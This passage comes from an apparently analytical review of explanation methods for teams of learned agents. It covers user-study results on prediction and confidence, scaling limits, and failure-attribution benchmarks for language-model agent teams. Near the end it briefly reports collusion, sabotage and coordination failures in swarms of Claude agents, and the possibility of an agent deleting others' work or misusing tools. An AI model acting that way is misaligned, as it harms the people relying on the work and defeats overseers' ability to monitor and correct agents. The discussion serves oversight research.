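n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 10)² ≈ 36

Three groups would need 108 people, slightly fewer than took part in 2022. Each person should judge perhaps 20 situations from a much larger set, so that the result doesn't depend on a few questions.

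The researchers should report scores for ordinary situations and breakdowns separately, because an explanation might help people predict the team's routine but not what robot I does without its partner. Such an explanation could still help someone planning around the robots, but an operator deciding when to step in would need one that improves predictions during breakdowns.

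## What studies of single learned agents add about prediction and confidence

Some studies of single agents have features that most team studies lack, such as participants who got no explanation, predictions about new situations, or a comparison of people's confidence with their accuracy. Their results may not apply to teams, because nearly all the agents in these studies acted alone. The results most likely to apply are those about people, such as how much information they can use at once.

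Evidence is limited even for single agents. Saulières reviewed 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 55 (23 percent) tested their method in a user study. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that studies that do involve people commonly rely on ratings.

### Predicting the next action

The clearest gains come from *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, in which 90 people watched clips of agents in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Each person got no explanation in one scenario, a causal explanation in another and a distal explanation in the third. A causal explanation gives the goal behind an action, for example that the agent trains soldiers in order to destroy more enemy units. A distal explanation adds the later action that this makes possible,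 such as an attack. People then watched four new clips and chose the next action from three options or answered "I don't know". These are the shares of correct answers:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight an enemy** | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper prints both) | 60% |
| **Rescue a missing unit** | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| **Build something with a person** | 46% | 50% | 81% |

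Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the last. That scenario asked people what they would do next to help the agent, so the 81 percent measures how well they coordinated with the agent rather than how well they predicted its actions. This result is the closest the study comes to teamwork, and it suggests that "robot II is fighting the fire so that robot I can clear the obstacle" would help an operator more than "robot II is fighting the fire to save the victim."

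Explanations don't always help people who work with an agent. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja and Ghuy, 2022) reports two experiments with teams of people and machines, in which the benefits of explanations depended strongly on who was in the team.

The results in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* are less encouraging. In a simple strategy game, a tank had to attack one of four objects on a map. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw one of four displays:

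- the game alone
- the game with reward bars, which divide each action's Q-value by type of reward
- the game with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the Q-values
- the game with both

At each of 14 decisions, people predicted the tank's target, then saw its actual choice and the explanation. If the explanations taught them how the agent chose, their predictions should have improved as the game went on. No group improved. Accuracy depended mostly on the decision:

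- At four decisions, at least 75 percent of the people without an explanation were right, which left little room for improvement.
- At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. No group did better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.
- At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best.

At one of those last three, a participant without an explanation correctly expected the tank to attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's own health, the enemies' health and which objects were friendly, and chose the wrong target. But the simple rule fails whenever the agent doesn't attack the weakest enemy, so a correct prediction doesn't show that a person understands the agent. A good test needs situations where the simple rule predicts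 the wrong action.

At every decision, people with both explanations also needed more extra time than the sum of what each explanation added alone. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Their display had six reward types for each of four actions, or 24 bars, plus the maps. The same display for three robots would have 72 bars.

The explanations did improve people's descriptions of how the agent made decisions. The researchers graded the descriptions participants gave at the end, and those with both explanations scored significantly higher than those with neither (p = 0.005). The result may be less certain than the p-value suggests, because the researchers assigned explanations to whole sessions but analyzed participants individually.

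Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, also noticed a flaw in the agent's Q-values. During training the agent sometimes attacked friendly units at random, and its Q-values still included the expected penalties for these attacks after they had stopped. Finding this flaw would help a developer, even though it might not help anyone predict the agent's next target.

### Recognizing an agent's goal

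Gyevnar and Towers point out that an agent's next action can be easy to guess and reveals little about a task with hundreds of steps. They suggest also asking people what the agent's overall goal is, what it is trying to do over the next few steps, or what would have to change for it to act differently. To test whether people can recognize goals, researchers can train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, so that the researchers know the right answers.

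Septon and colleagues studied agents that drove on a highway or played Pac-Man. For pairs of rewards, such as those for speeding up and changing lanes, 127 highway participants and 159 Pac-Man participants said which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent. Some groups saw situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and others saw situations chosen at random. For each selection method, one group saw still images with reward bars and the other saw short videos without them.

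The bars improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and people who had both did no better overall than people who had the bars with random situations. The combination did best in one difficult comparison, for a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes:

| | With reward bars | Without |
|---|---|---|
| **HIGHLIGHTS** | 55% | 26% |
| **Random situations** | 44% | 18% |

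With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, so the videos seem to have misled people. In a similarly close comparison in Pac-Man, the two groups with HIGHLIGHTS did best, but at 30 and 31 percent also did no better than guessing.

The reward bars had an advantage, because the question was which reward mattered more and the bars gave a value for each. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they also based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, which the bars show. Asking what the agents would do in a new situation would be a fairer test.

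A comparison from October 2025 used explanations that differ more from one another. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four Pac-Man agents: one to eat dots, one to eat power pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a game situation with an explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Everyone used four kinds of explanation: a clip of what the agent did in a similar situation during training, a forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps, a sentence naming its next action, and a saliency map. In the table, a confident answer is one that the person marked "confident" or "very confident":

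| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers that were confident | Correct when confident | Correct otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clip from training** | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 46% |
| **Reward forecast** | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 34% |
| **Next action** | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 30% |
| **Saliency map** | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 22% |

Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and only the clips raised accuracy clearly above that for every goal. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which people recognized half the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

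Participants always had some explanation when they answered, but the sentence naming the next action comes close to having none. Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a sentence as a "no explanation" condition, because it describes what the agent does without giving a reason. Compared with that sentence, the clips added 24 percentage points, the reward forecast added 6 and the saliency maps subtracted 6.

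The best explanation was therefore a recording of the agent, which someone who oversees robots can usually watch anyway. Reward bars did beat short videos in the study by Septon and colleagues, but on a question whose answer the bars nearly showed.

### Confidence without accuracy

Across all four explanations, people were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38 percent of those confident answers were right. Confidence was a weak sign of accuracy with the clips, but with the next action, only 21 percent of the 48 "very confident" answers were right.

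People's ratings of their own understanding were no better a guide to their accuracy. They gave the clips 3.56 out of 5 and the next action 3.50, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the clips. The reward forecast had the lowest rating, 3.01, and the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings can't show whether an explanation works. They acknowledge that each person answered only four questions per explanation, that several people found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that the survey didn't check whether people were still paying attention. These weaknesses may have lowered accuracy, but they don't explain why people were so confident.

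Explanations can also help people answer more accurately without making them more confident. In the highway study by Septon and colleagues, people were more accurate with the reward bars than without them, but their confidence and satisfaction were about the same.

Written summaries show the opposite pattern. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model summarized an agent's behavior from records of 50 runs. Of 192 people who compared such a text with a HIGHLIGHTS video, 75.5 percent preferred the text. They then used either the text or the video to pick out the matching agent from three clips, for three different agents. Accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent, but people with the text were significantly more confident for one of the three.

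With about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than 20 percentage points, so text and video may not work equally well. But the result does show that a strong preference is poor evidence of a large benefit. One participant liked the text because it explained why the agent sometimes turned at unexpected corners. The language model had only records of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave for a turn was its own interpretation.

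*ReShap* (November 2026) asked 50 people to work out what a decision tree would do in four Pac-Man situations and then rate how much they trusted it. The researchers scored the answers against the tree, not the agent it imitates. The tree branches on unnamed numbers, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, so a person could get all four answers right without learning anything about ghosts or pills. The study questions also seem to belong to a different tree, since they give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the tree printed in the paper starts with feature 13. The study had no comparison group, so it only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that its method preserves human comprehension and trust.

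### Are teams harder to predict?

A team is probably harder to predict than a single agent, because an observer has to predict several actions at once. In the StarCraft study, the best result for predicting an agent's next action was 80 percent. A person who predicted each of three robots that accurately, with independent errors, would be right about all three only 51 percent of the time. The people who ran out of time with 24 bars and a set of maps for a single tank would presumably struggle with three tanks.

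On the other hand, coordination makes a team more regular. The uncertainty about two agents' actions, measured in bits, is

H(a₁, a₂) = H(a₁) + H(a₂) − I(a₁; a₂)

where H is the uncertainty and I is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. If both agents in the button game follow the same coin, each action has an uncertainty of 1 bit, but so does the pair, because knowing one action gives away the other. With separate coins, the pair has an uncertainty of 2 bits. Stable roles have a similar effect. If one of two robots always scouts while the other carries, an observer who sees the first one leave knows what the second will do. The task itself can also rule out possibilities. When a fire blocks the way to an obstacle, nobody needs to wonder which the robots will deal with first.

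An observer must know about this regularity to benefit from it, and common sense may not reveal it. People often predict what a single agent will do by asking what would be sensible. Participants in the study by Towers and colleagues seem to have done this when they knew only the next action. They answered "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" 86 times, although each was correct 100 times. But when two robots meet at a doorway, it may be equally sensible for either to go first. A team that has settled on one order will follow it reliably, and an observer can learn the order only by watching or being told. Explanations could therefore be more useful for teams than for single agents. They could also do more harm, because an observer who relies on such a convention may be confidently wrong when a robot breaks down and the others stop following it.

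None of these experiments compares predictions of a team with predictions of a single agent. To test whether people use a team's coordination in their predictions, researchers could tell them what one robot does and ask what the others will do. The hint would improve the predictions of people who know how the robots coordinate, but not those of people who know only each robot's habits.

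## Whether the methods work for large populations of agents

Most of the teams described so far have between two and ten members, but a large warehouse can run hundreds of robots. As a team grows, an explanation can take too long to compute, become inaccurate, or contain more than a person can understand. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Computing time

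A policy abstraction with F yes-or-no features for each of N agents has up to 2^(N×F) abstract states. With six features per robot, each extra robot multiplies that limit by 64, and 19 robots would have about 2 × 10³⁴ possible states. (Boggess and colleagues print a much looser limit in their 2022 paper, with F^N in the exponent.) Trained teams visit very few of these states, so the abstraction itself stays small. Simplifying the logical formulas takes much longer. These are their times for answering a "when" question on a laptop:

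| Team | Abstract states reached | Without relevance filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search and rescue, 3 robots** | 63 | 0.07 s | 0.001 s |
| **Search and rescue, 4 robots** | 732 | Over an hour | 0.03 s |
| **Search and rescue, 5 robots** | 839 | Over an hour | 0.07 s |
| **Foraging, 9 agents** | 482 | Over an hour | 0.2 s |
| **Warehouse, 4 robots** | 16 | 3.3 s | 0.08 s |
| **Warehouse, 19 robots** | 114 | Over an hour | 3.9 s |

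The researchers stopped each calculation after an hour. Calculations for unfiltered "why not" questions timed out for the same four teams. Answering "what" questions doesn't require Quine–McCluskey and took about 0.02 seconds even with 19 robots.

In the worst case, the work that Quine–McCluskey does on n features grows in proportion to

3ⁿ / ln n

where n counts the features of all the agents together. One more robot with six features multiplies this by more than 600. For three robots with six features each, n is 18 and the formula gives about 134 million. For the rescue question, the filter leaves two features per robot, so n is 6 and the result is about 400.

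Questions about whole plans take longer to answer. In Boggess and colleagues' 2023 experiments, their method took 1.4 seconds to confirm that a team of nine agents could carry out a proposed plan, but 126.8 seconds to reject another plan and explain why. Rejecting a plan requires extra runs of the team and a separate explanation for each failure. In theory, the model checker's running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the plan. The experiments can't show how much plan length matters, because larger teams also had longer plans with more failures.

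Hasse diagrams require much less computation. Boggess and colleagues calculate that the worst-case work for N agents and T tasks is proportional to N × T² + T⁴. By that formula, four robots with 19 tasks require about 132,000 units of work, and 100 robots with the same tasks require only about 166,000. In the 2025 experiments, summarizing 100 runs took less than a second in every setting. The largest settings had nine agents or 19 tasks, but not both. For one of the two training algorithms, the researchers had to use smaller foraging and warehouse teams because training didn't converge on the larger ones.

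Decision trees take hours to train, although they give answers immediately afterwards. For seven traffic lights, Chen and colleagues report 3.1 hours for HYDRAVIPER, 14.5 for MAVIPER and 21 for IVIPER. Verifying trees can also be slow. Farooq and Iqbal needed 18 minutes for three drones, 52 minutes for five and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven. The time grew 2.9-fold from three drones to five and 4.3-fold from five to seven, which doesn't support their description of the growth as slower than exponential. The formula they fitted to these times gives 92 minutes for three drones, five times the measured figure. They acknowledge that teams of more than seven or eight drones would need a different approach.

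### Accuracy

Suppose a surrogate policy predicts each agent's action correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets every agent right at once falls quickly as the team grows:

| Agents | All right at once | Accuracy per agent needed to get all right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 77% | 97.9% |
| **20** | 36% | 99.5% |
| **100** | 0.6% | 99.9% |

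Errors are rarely independent, though, so the accuracy of individual surrogates doesn't determine how often all of them are right at once. If 20 agents' surrogates are each right 95 percent of the time, all 20 are right 95 percent of the time when their mistakes always coincide, but at least one could be wrong at every step when their mistakes never coincide.

Predicting every agent correctly is also a stricter standard than many observers need. With 1,000 robots and independent errors, the number of correct predictions would nearly always be between 930 and 970. An observer who wants to know how many robots will head north can get a good forecast from a surrogate that almost never gets the whole team right. But someone about to walk down an aisle needs correct predictions for the particular robots in it.

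Large teams also need more recordings. In the 2022 experiments, Boggess and colleagues evaluated each team for at most 10,000 steps. The nine foraging agents produced 5,841 different transitions, so the team made each one less than twice on average. Many of the probabilities used to find the team's "most likely" path must therefore be estimated from one or two observations.

Safety limits can also become useless as the number of agents grows. Farooq and Iqbal's upper limit on the probability of a collision is the sum of the risks for every pair of drones. At a risk of 0.03 percent per pair, the limit for ten drones (45 pairs) is 1.35 percent, above their safety threshold of 1 percent. For a hundred drones (4,950 pairs), it is about 149 percent, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100 percent.

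### How much a person can read

A chart can stay small if there are few tasks. The 2022 method's chart for the 19 warehouse robots had 19 rows and two columns. The number of conditions in an answer can grow faster. With the relevance filter, the answer to a "when" question in search and rescue had four clauses for three robots, six clauses for four robots and ten clauses for five robots.

For nine search-and-rescue robots, the 2025 diagrams need more points than the rival summary to cover the same 100 runs. The rival summary, a separate graph for each robot, has 534 points in total. One diagram has only eight points, but it covers a single run. All 100 runs produced different diagrams, so showing them all would take 800 points.

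Boggess and colleagues point out that these 100 diagrams had only six different arrow counts, which they see as a sign of regularity. However, a diagram that puts the fire before the obstacle has as many arrows as one that puts the obstacle first, and an operator would need to know which order is right.

Written answers can fail in the same way. The warehouse answer with 153 uncertain conditions is one example, and the rival method's answer to the same question had 267, all presented as certain. Both took less than a second to compute, so faster software would not make them more useful.

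### Leaving agents out, or grouping them

The simplest remedy, which Boggess and colleagues suggest, is to limit a diagram to the robots that matter to the user, such as those nearby. But leaving out the other robots can remove information about the ones that remain. In the rescue team, only robot II works on both the fire and the obstacle, so only its log records that the fire came first. If an operator selects robots I and III, the diagram still places both tasks before the rescue but no longer shows which of the two came first.

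Another option is to describe kinds of robots instead of individuals. If any two of 20 ground robots can clear an obstacle, an explanation can give the single condition "any two ground robots" instead of listing all 190 possible pairs. This is accurate only if the robots are interchangeable. If the team has learned to leave obstacles to robots 4 and 7, the shorter description omits that.

HYDRAVIPER divides agents into groups to reduce the number of joint actions it has to examine. It represents the agents as points in a network, with stronger links between agents that are closer together. Standard software then splits the network into groups of similar size while cutting as little total link strength as possible. For the seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt, the links followed the roads. Splitting the lights into two groups reduced the number of joint actions from 1,944 for all seven lights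 to 72 for the larger group. The trees performed about as well as before with these groups, but worse with random ones.

The number of joint actions fell by a factor of 27, but the total running time fell by only 20 percent, so most of the time went to other work. The savings would matter more in a larger city. A hundred lights with three settings each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint actions, and dividing them into 20 groups of five reduces the total to 4,860.

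Grouping can miss situations that matter across groups, because when HYDRAVIPER decides which situations matter to one group, it assumes that every agent outside the group acts like the expert. If two robots that could each put out a fire are in different groups, HYDRAVIPER gives the fire no weight for either group, which is the same mistake IVIPER makes for individual robots. Grouping also doesn't reduce how much the observer has to read, because each traffic light still has its own tree.

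### Describing the average agent

Mean-field methods, which take their name from physics, go further and replace a crowd with its average. Instead of estimating a value for every combination of actions, they estimate

Q(s, aᵢ, ā)

where aᵢ is one agent's action and ā is the share of the other agents taking each action. If there are five actions, ā consists of five percentages, whether the crowd has ten members or 10,000. An explanation in these terms might be "a robot avoids an aisle when more than a third of the others are heading there." This is short, and it can be accurate if each agent responds to the crowd as a whole and it doesn't matter which robot does what.

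The average leaves out who coordinates with whom. Suppose 100 agents play the button game, which rewards only matching choices, in 50 pairs, and half of all the agents press:

| How partners choose | Share of agents pressing | Average reward per pair |
|---|---|---|
| **They always match** | 50% | 6 |
| **They choose independently** | 50% | 3 |
| **They never match** | 50% | 0 |

All three populations have the same average behavior, so an observer who knows only the average can't tell a well-coordinated population from one that always fails. The observer can also miss a specialist. If one robot in 100 opens the door for all the others, its action makes up only 1 percent of the average.

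Displays for supervising swarms, or large groups of robots, often summarize the swarm by showing density on a map or drawing a single shape with a center and a direction. If half the robots go around a building to the left and half to the right, the shape's center is inside the building, where there are no robots. A density map avoids this mistake but doesn't show which robots are working together.

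A display can also show the swarm as a whole and draw attention to robots that behave unusually, but this works only if false alarms are rare. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of robots at each check, an operator with 1,000 robots gets about ten false alarms per check. The operator's time also limits how many robots one person can supervise, however good the display is. If each robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can look after at most ten.

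### Teams of language models

Some of the largest agent teams now consist of language models. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using general tools, a shared database and layered safety controls. In September, dozens of agents under one researcher had written the first complete version in 11 days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the newer model took 30 hours. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they produced 30,000 hours of activity, which one person working full time would need about 15 years to watch in real time.

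A program can check every step of a formal proof, so observers can trust the result without watching all of the agents' work. Few tasks have such a check, and this check covers only the proof. The proof could still be valid if one agent had deleted another's work or used a tool it wasn't supposed to. An observer responsible for the agents' conduct needs the safety controls and the records as well as the proof checker.

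A group of agents can also go wrong when no individual agent seems to have a serious fault. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with swarms of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but did worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine into unwanted results for the group, and that existing institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough.

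Language-model agents have one advantage for an observer, which is that they exchange messages people can read. But most of the methods described so far rely on assumptions that fail for them:

- **A fixed set of actions.** HIGHLIGHTS, VIPER and COMA compare all the actions an agent could take. A language model can write almost anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 pieces.
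- **Cheap reruns.** A simulator can replay a gridworld thousands of times. At the price Anthropic lists for Fable 5.2, a million pieces of output cost $40. Suppose a run has 100 steps and produces that much output. Testing each step with ten reruns from that point on would take 1,000 reruns, with about half a million pieces of output each, and cost about $20,000. A rerun also can't take back an email or undo a change to someone else's website.
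- **A known list of tasks.** Charts and Hasse diagrams need to know which tasks exist and when each is complete. Language-model agents often invent their own subtasks, and two agents may describe the same one in different words.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers have therefore concentrated on a narrower question, which is where a failed run went wrong. This is harder than it sounds, because language-model agents can fail silently. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. The usual target is the earliest decisive error:

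t* = the first step t at which correcting the action would have turned failure into success

This is a form of counterfactual influence, like the measures for trained teams, but it starts from a written log, often without a simulator.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying which agent caused a team's failure and at which step. Each log from its 127 systems has labels for the responsible agent, the step and the reason. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds. Of the 184 logs, 126 come from automatically generated teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built team. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original accuracy in finding the step was 25.5 percent for the generated teams and 8.8 percent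 for the hand-built one.

Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step that caused it. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Even so, methods often name the wrong agent. In one set of *POIROT* (2026) tests, a group of agents investigated faults that the researchers had planted in a financial trading team. The group named the right agent in 48 to 67 percent of 102 trials, depending on the language model, compared with 33 to 54 percent for a model working alone.

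Methods for finding the step have become more accurate since 2025. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs each log through a language model and uses the model's internal signals to rank the steps. The table shows how often the top-ranked step was correct in their October 2026 tests, with results for GPT-5.6 Luna, which judged the logs step by step, and for a random choice as comparisons. TraceElephant comes from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

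| Benchmark | ReCast | GPT-5.6 Luna | Random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who&When, generated teams** | 45% | 32% | 16% |
| **Who&When, hand-built team** | 33% | 19% | 6% |
| **TraceElephant, Captain-Agent** | 36% | 29% | 13% |
| **TraceElephant, Magentic-One** | 27% | 16% | 6% |
| **AFTraj-2K** | 84% | 54% | 11% |
| **Who&When Pro** | 91% | 64% | 26% |

On the first four benchmarks, the best method picks the wrong step more than half the time. Some gains also come from only a few logs. For the hand-built team in Who&When, ReCast beats the next best method by 9 percentage points, or about five of the 58 logs. A list of several candidate steps is more useful than a single pick. On the Captain-Agent logs, ReCast's top five included the correct step 78 percent of the time, so a person who checked all five would usually find it.

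The two high scores need more caution. For those benchmarks, Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on other logs from the same benchmark, while for the first four they used a separate collection. The failures in Who&When Pro are also artificial, because its creators inserted an error at one step and let the run continue. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show that this can reveal which step is faulty. In one system, ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time.

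Xu and Gao then trained language models on ALFAgent's labels. These models got nearly every answer right, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the steps after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which wouldn't help with a real failure.

AFTraj contains both inserted errors and failures that happened naturally. On this benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that looks at the words of one step at a time:

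| | Inserted errors | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Word classifier** | 66% | 20% | 50% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 48% | 55% | 50% |

The two have the same overall score, but the classifier would be a poor choice for diagnosing real failures. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, so we don't know whether its high scores depend on similar clues. ReCast's results on the first four benchmarks are a safer guide to what an operator can expect.

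These benchmarks also assume that each failure has one decisive error, which becomes less plausible as teams grow. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of making an error serious enough to ruin the result. In a team of five, two or more agents make such an error in about one run in 1,000. In a team of 1,000, this happens in nearly every run, with ten serious errors on average. Correcting only one of them wouldn't prevent the failure, so the run would have no decisive error.
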